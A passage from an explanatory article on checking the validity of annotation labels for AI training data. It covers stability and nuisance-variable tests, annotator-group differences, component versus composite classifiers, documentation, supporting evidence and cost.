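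The paper's test of the "gratitude" label in GoEmotions provides entries for the stability and nuisance variable cards. For stability, the researchers made eight versions of a gratitude score by varying the small embedding model, how it combined word information, and whether the text kept its capitals and punctuation. On 2,000 comments, agreement measured by intraclass correlation was 0.85 for a single version and 0.98 for the average of all eight.

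The nuisance card looks much worse but does not show a fault, because the topic features can include the words people use to thank each other. Those features alone explained about 78% of the variance in the score, and adding length and style raised this by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The regression also used a model's score rather than the human label, so it could not show whether GoEmotions' annotators had confused gratitude with a topic. A further test used the human label, which the topic, length and style features already predicted well. Adding the gratitude score raised the AUC from 0.966 to 0.983, which means the chance that a comment without the label ranked above one with it fell from 3.4% to 1.7%. The score therefore contained some information about gratitude that the supposed nuisance variables lacked.

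The individual mistakes are better evidence of a problem. The score was high for a sarcastic comment that thanked someone for being ungrateful, which suggests that it depended on the words of thanks and not on their meaning. It was low for "Daily would be great, but... work...", which the annotators had labelled as gratitude, perhaps by mistake.

A fairer test would remove thanking expressions from the topic features and repeat the regression. If the remaining words still explained most of the score, the measure would probably depend on what people tend to be grateful for. Another approach is the paper's "counterfactual neutralization", which subtracts the score of a rewritten text that keeps the topic but not the construct. For example, a researcher could subtract the score of "You gave me a lift to the station" from that of "Thanks for the lift to the station." This should remove much of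 the effect of the topic if the rewriting changes nothing else, but it would not solve the problem of sarcasm.

### When groups read a component differently

Step 7 also includes a check on whether groups of annotators understand a component in the same way. This is the differential item functioning analysis that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Psychologists usually compare people who are at the same level on whatever the test measures. In annotation, the replies are what people measure, so the comparison is between replies that the two groups rate alike overall:

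log-odds of "yes" on one component = a + b × score on the other components + c × group

If c is clearly different from zero, the groups treat that component differently. Suppose that, among replies with the same score on the other components, 60% of younger annotators and 40% of older annotators see emotional support. The odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for younger annotators and 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67 for older ones, so the odds ratio is 2.25. If older annotators were just stricter in general, this difference would not appear, because they would give lower scores on the other components too.

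Interviews can then reveal the reason. Older annotators might read "Please get some sleep tonight" as an order, while younger ones read it as care. If the company wants one definition, it should settle such cases in the guideline. If its users differ in the same way, it may prefer to keep both sets of ratings.

A related method compares how strict annotators are with different kinds of text. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied it to the hate speech ratings that Kennedy and colleagues had collected. Both studies used a statistical model in which the chance of a higher rating depends on four things:

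log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability of rating k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower rating. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the component is (genocide is more extreme than insult), α is how strict the annotator is about applying the component, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up to rating k.

Sachdeva and colleagues estimated α separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. With a comment's overall hatefulness held constant, a typical Black annotator's odds of choosing the higher rating were 1.42 times as high when the comment targeted Black people. For a typical white annotator, the figure was 0.97. Agreement was similar within the two groups, so the usual reliability check would not have detected the difference.

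Rating components separately can show where annotator groups differ. On one abusive comment about a Black person, Black annotators gave higher ratings for disrespect, insult and humiliation, but the groups agreed about violence. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling these differences bias because there is no clear correct rating to compare them with. If people recognize abuse of their own group more readily, a developer who automatically adjusted the ratings to remove the differences would lose useful information.

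Tests that compare groups need many annotators and several questions per construct, and their results can be hard to interpret. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that patterns in answers to questions about hate speech differed with annotators' age and personality, but notes that these patterns do not directly show how the annotators' beliefs differ. The study tested "strict" invariance, which also requires equal random error in each group, so the differences may only mean that one group answered less consistently.

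### Small models and conflicting components (steps 8 and 9)

In step 8, the company trains one small classifier on the original composite label and another on the separate components, using the same replies. The two may do about equally well on ordinary held-out replies. When Kennedy and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large to predict a comment's hate score directly, its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.839. Models that predicted the ten components and then combined them reached 0.841 to 0.843. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa had increased the correlation more, from 0.824 to 0.839.

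Even the gain of 0.004 may not come entirely from the components, because the component models also received an estimate of each annotator's strictness. The researchers had also calculated the hate score from the ten component ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would do if annotators had answered only one question about hate speech. A clearer advantage of predicting the components is that a moderator can see whether a high score comes from insults or from threats.

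The company can also test whether its classifiers recognize obvious expressions of each component. Low and colleagues did this for mental health topics, using clinicians' lists of typical phrases. Two versions of a simple method based on embeddings had the same average AUC of 0.82 on crisis-counselling conversations. The version that compared texts with one typical phrase recognized 51% of the listed phrases. The version that used many phrases recognized all of them, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers had built it from the same lists. Gemma 7B, a small language model, also had an AUC of 0.82 and recognized 91% of the phrases on average, but only half of those for its weakest topic.

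Step 9 is to compare the models on cases where the components conflict. The company has four qualities to consider: recognizing the feeling, perspective-taking, emotional support and endorsing the user's account. These form six pairs. For each pair, it writes 20 sets of two replies to the same message, one strong on the first quality and weak on the second, and the other the reverse. Counsellors decide beforehand which reply fits the intended use better. The results might look like this:

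| Classifier trained on | Correlation with labels on ordinary replies | Better reply chosen in 120 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Composite label | 0.86 | 56% |
| Separate components | 0.87 | 81% |

Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time, so the composite classifier is almost no help when the qualities conflict. The second classifier does better because the company can apply the rule from step 1 to its scores, requiring a minimum on each component and rejecting replies that endorse a doubtful claim. If both had done equally well, the single label would have been the simpler choice.

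Classifiers cannot show how a chatbot will behave, so the company also fine-tunes two small conversational models on the replies each classifier ranks highest. It keeps the number and average length of the replies the same and repeats each training run several times. Then it counts how often each model tells users that the doctors have given up. The company would still need to check a good result on the full-sized model, since the experiments on warmth suggest that small and large models can react differently to the same kind of training.

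### Documenting the result

After the last step, the company should record what it found, including the problems it could not fix. Its entry for one component might read:

| Item | Entry for "emotional support" |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing replies for fine-tuning; not for assessing counsellors |
| Definition | Version 3, which merges concern with validation of feelings |
| Annotators | 30 adults, with age, gender and first language; individual answers included |
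| Expert review | Concern: 8 of 10 called it essential; validation reworded after 4 of 10 did |
| Nuisance variables | Scores rose with length in the pilot; guideline since changed |
| Groups | Older annotators less likely to see support in advice |
| Known errors | Classifier overrates stock expressions of sympathy |

Individual answers are especially valuable because later users cannot recover them from averages. Sachdeva and colleagues note that many machine-learning datasets lack information about annotators' demographics, independence, reliability and pay. *The Proxy Presumption* compares its cards to data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 as a standard way to describe language datasets.

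### Which steps have evidence behind them?

Few of these steps have been directly shown to improve a trained model. The evidence is strongest for dealing with nuisance variables. For text in African American English, for example, relabelling the data worked better than trying to correct a model trained on biased labels.

The evidence for labeling components separately is mixed. In the GPT-2 experiment, one component of empathy reduced toxic text much more than the others, a difference that a composite label would have hidden. But separate labels barely improved the prediction of hate scores, and a reward model trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better on a standard test than one trained on five HelpSteer2 attributes. Neither of these tests focused on cases where the components conflict, which is where separate labels should help most.

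The evidence that precise definitions help is weaker. In the study of 18 empathy tasks, ratings of the definitions helped predict how well training on one task carried over to another, but the study did not show that better definitions caused better transfer.

Support for expert review, factor analysis, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio and tests for differences between groups comes mainly from measurement theory and experience with questionnaires. A model will probably learn a fault in its labels, but that does not show how much a particular check will help. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to train identical models on labels from before and after a review. *The Proxy Presumption* acknowledges that it has not carried out its whole protocol on a new dataset.

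### Cost and false precision

Reviewing a label's components can be expensive. The company's pilot requires 9,000 answers (300 replies × 3 annotators × 10 questions), plus any work by experts. Large projects cost much more. Kennedy and colleagues paid each annotator $7, or about $78,000 in total.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers can learn something from small sets of repeated items, and that the question is how to spend a limited budget well. A smaller pilot could use 100 replies, two annotators and one question for each of the five parts, then repeat 30 of the replies two weeks later. This would take 1,300 answers, about a seventh as many, and still identify the least reliable components. But it would not allow factor analysis or comparisons between groups, and repeating items cannot reveal that an annotator consistently misunderstands a question. Short interviews with both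 annotators would catch some of these misunderstandings.

Randhawa and colleagues show that components can be labeled on a modest budget. They paid two annotators in Pakistan $360 each, a local monthly research salary, to label nearly 1,500 questions, including the training batches. Training a small classifier for one component then took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Labels from GPT-4o were cheaper but less accurate. Classifiers trained only on its labels reached an F1 of 0.85 for warmth and 0.77 for understanding, compared with 0.92 and 0.87 for those trained on human labels.

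The more serious objection is that these figures look more precise than they are. If ten experts are a random sample of all suitable experts, a ratio of 0.8 from them has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1. A correlation of 0.60 between two components has an interval of 0.46 to 0.71 with 100 replies, and 0.52 to 0.67 with 300. A pilot of this size is therefore too small to distinguish a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of 0.84 from one of 0.86. False alarms are also likely. If the company tests five nuisance variables on four components at the usual 5% level, it should expect one apparent problem even if none exists.

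These figures still help developers choose which replies to read and which questions to ask annotators. A developer with very little money could skip most of the figures and write the conflicting replies first. Twenty such replies take about a day to write, and they directly test the label on the distinctions the intended use depends on.
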